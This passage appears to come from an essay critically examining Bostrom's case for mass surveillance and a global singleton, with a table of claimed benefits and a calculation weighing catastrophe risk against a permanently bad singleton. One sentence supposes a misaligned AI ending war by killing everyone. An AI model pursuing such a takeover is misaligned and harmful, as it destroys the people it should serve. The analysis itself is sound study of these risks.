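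Bostrom concludes that general protection would require two things. Each state would have to be able to stop almost any individual preparing an attack, and the world would need a way to make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons not to. To illustrate the first, he describes a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send recordings to an AI, which alerts the authorities to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that surveillance and global government could have very serious drawbacks, but says almost nothing about them in the paper.

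Some of these benefits would come from any singleton, while others require a good one:

| Claimed benefit | Would any singleton provide it? |
|---|---|
| No wars or arms races between independent powers | Yes, because no such powers would remain |
| No race to use up resources in space | Yes, but the singleton might use them up itself |
| No private use of catastrophic weapons | Probably, if the weapons threatened its rule |
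| No extreme inequality | No, a dictator could keep almost everything |
| No competition that makes lives miserable | Yes, but it might cause the same suffering itself |

Even the benefits that any singleton would provide, such as an end to war, may not help people much, because a misaligned AI could end war by killing everyone. The surveillance that stops a terrorist from building a weapon could also stop citizens from removing a dictator. Bostrom himself says that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable.

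His argument also supports a singleton more than a single winner, since a binding agreement among several states could provide the same benefits. Bostrom thinks a singleton created before anyone gained a decisive advantage might share its benefits more fairly. It could also preserve different societies, so that if one failed, the others would not fail with it.

The appeal of the gamble depends partly on how far ahead we look. Suppose a world without a singleton has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, and a singleton would remove that risk but have a 50% chance of being permanently bad. Without a singleton, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% over the next century and passes 50% after about 690 years. The gamble is therefore a bad one for someone concerned with the next century, but might be worth taking for the sake of the next million years. The long-term case for a singleton is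 weaker if independent powers can gradually reduce the annual risk, or if people could recover from the catastrophe but not from a bad singleton.
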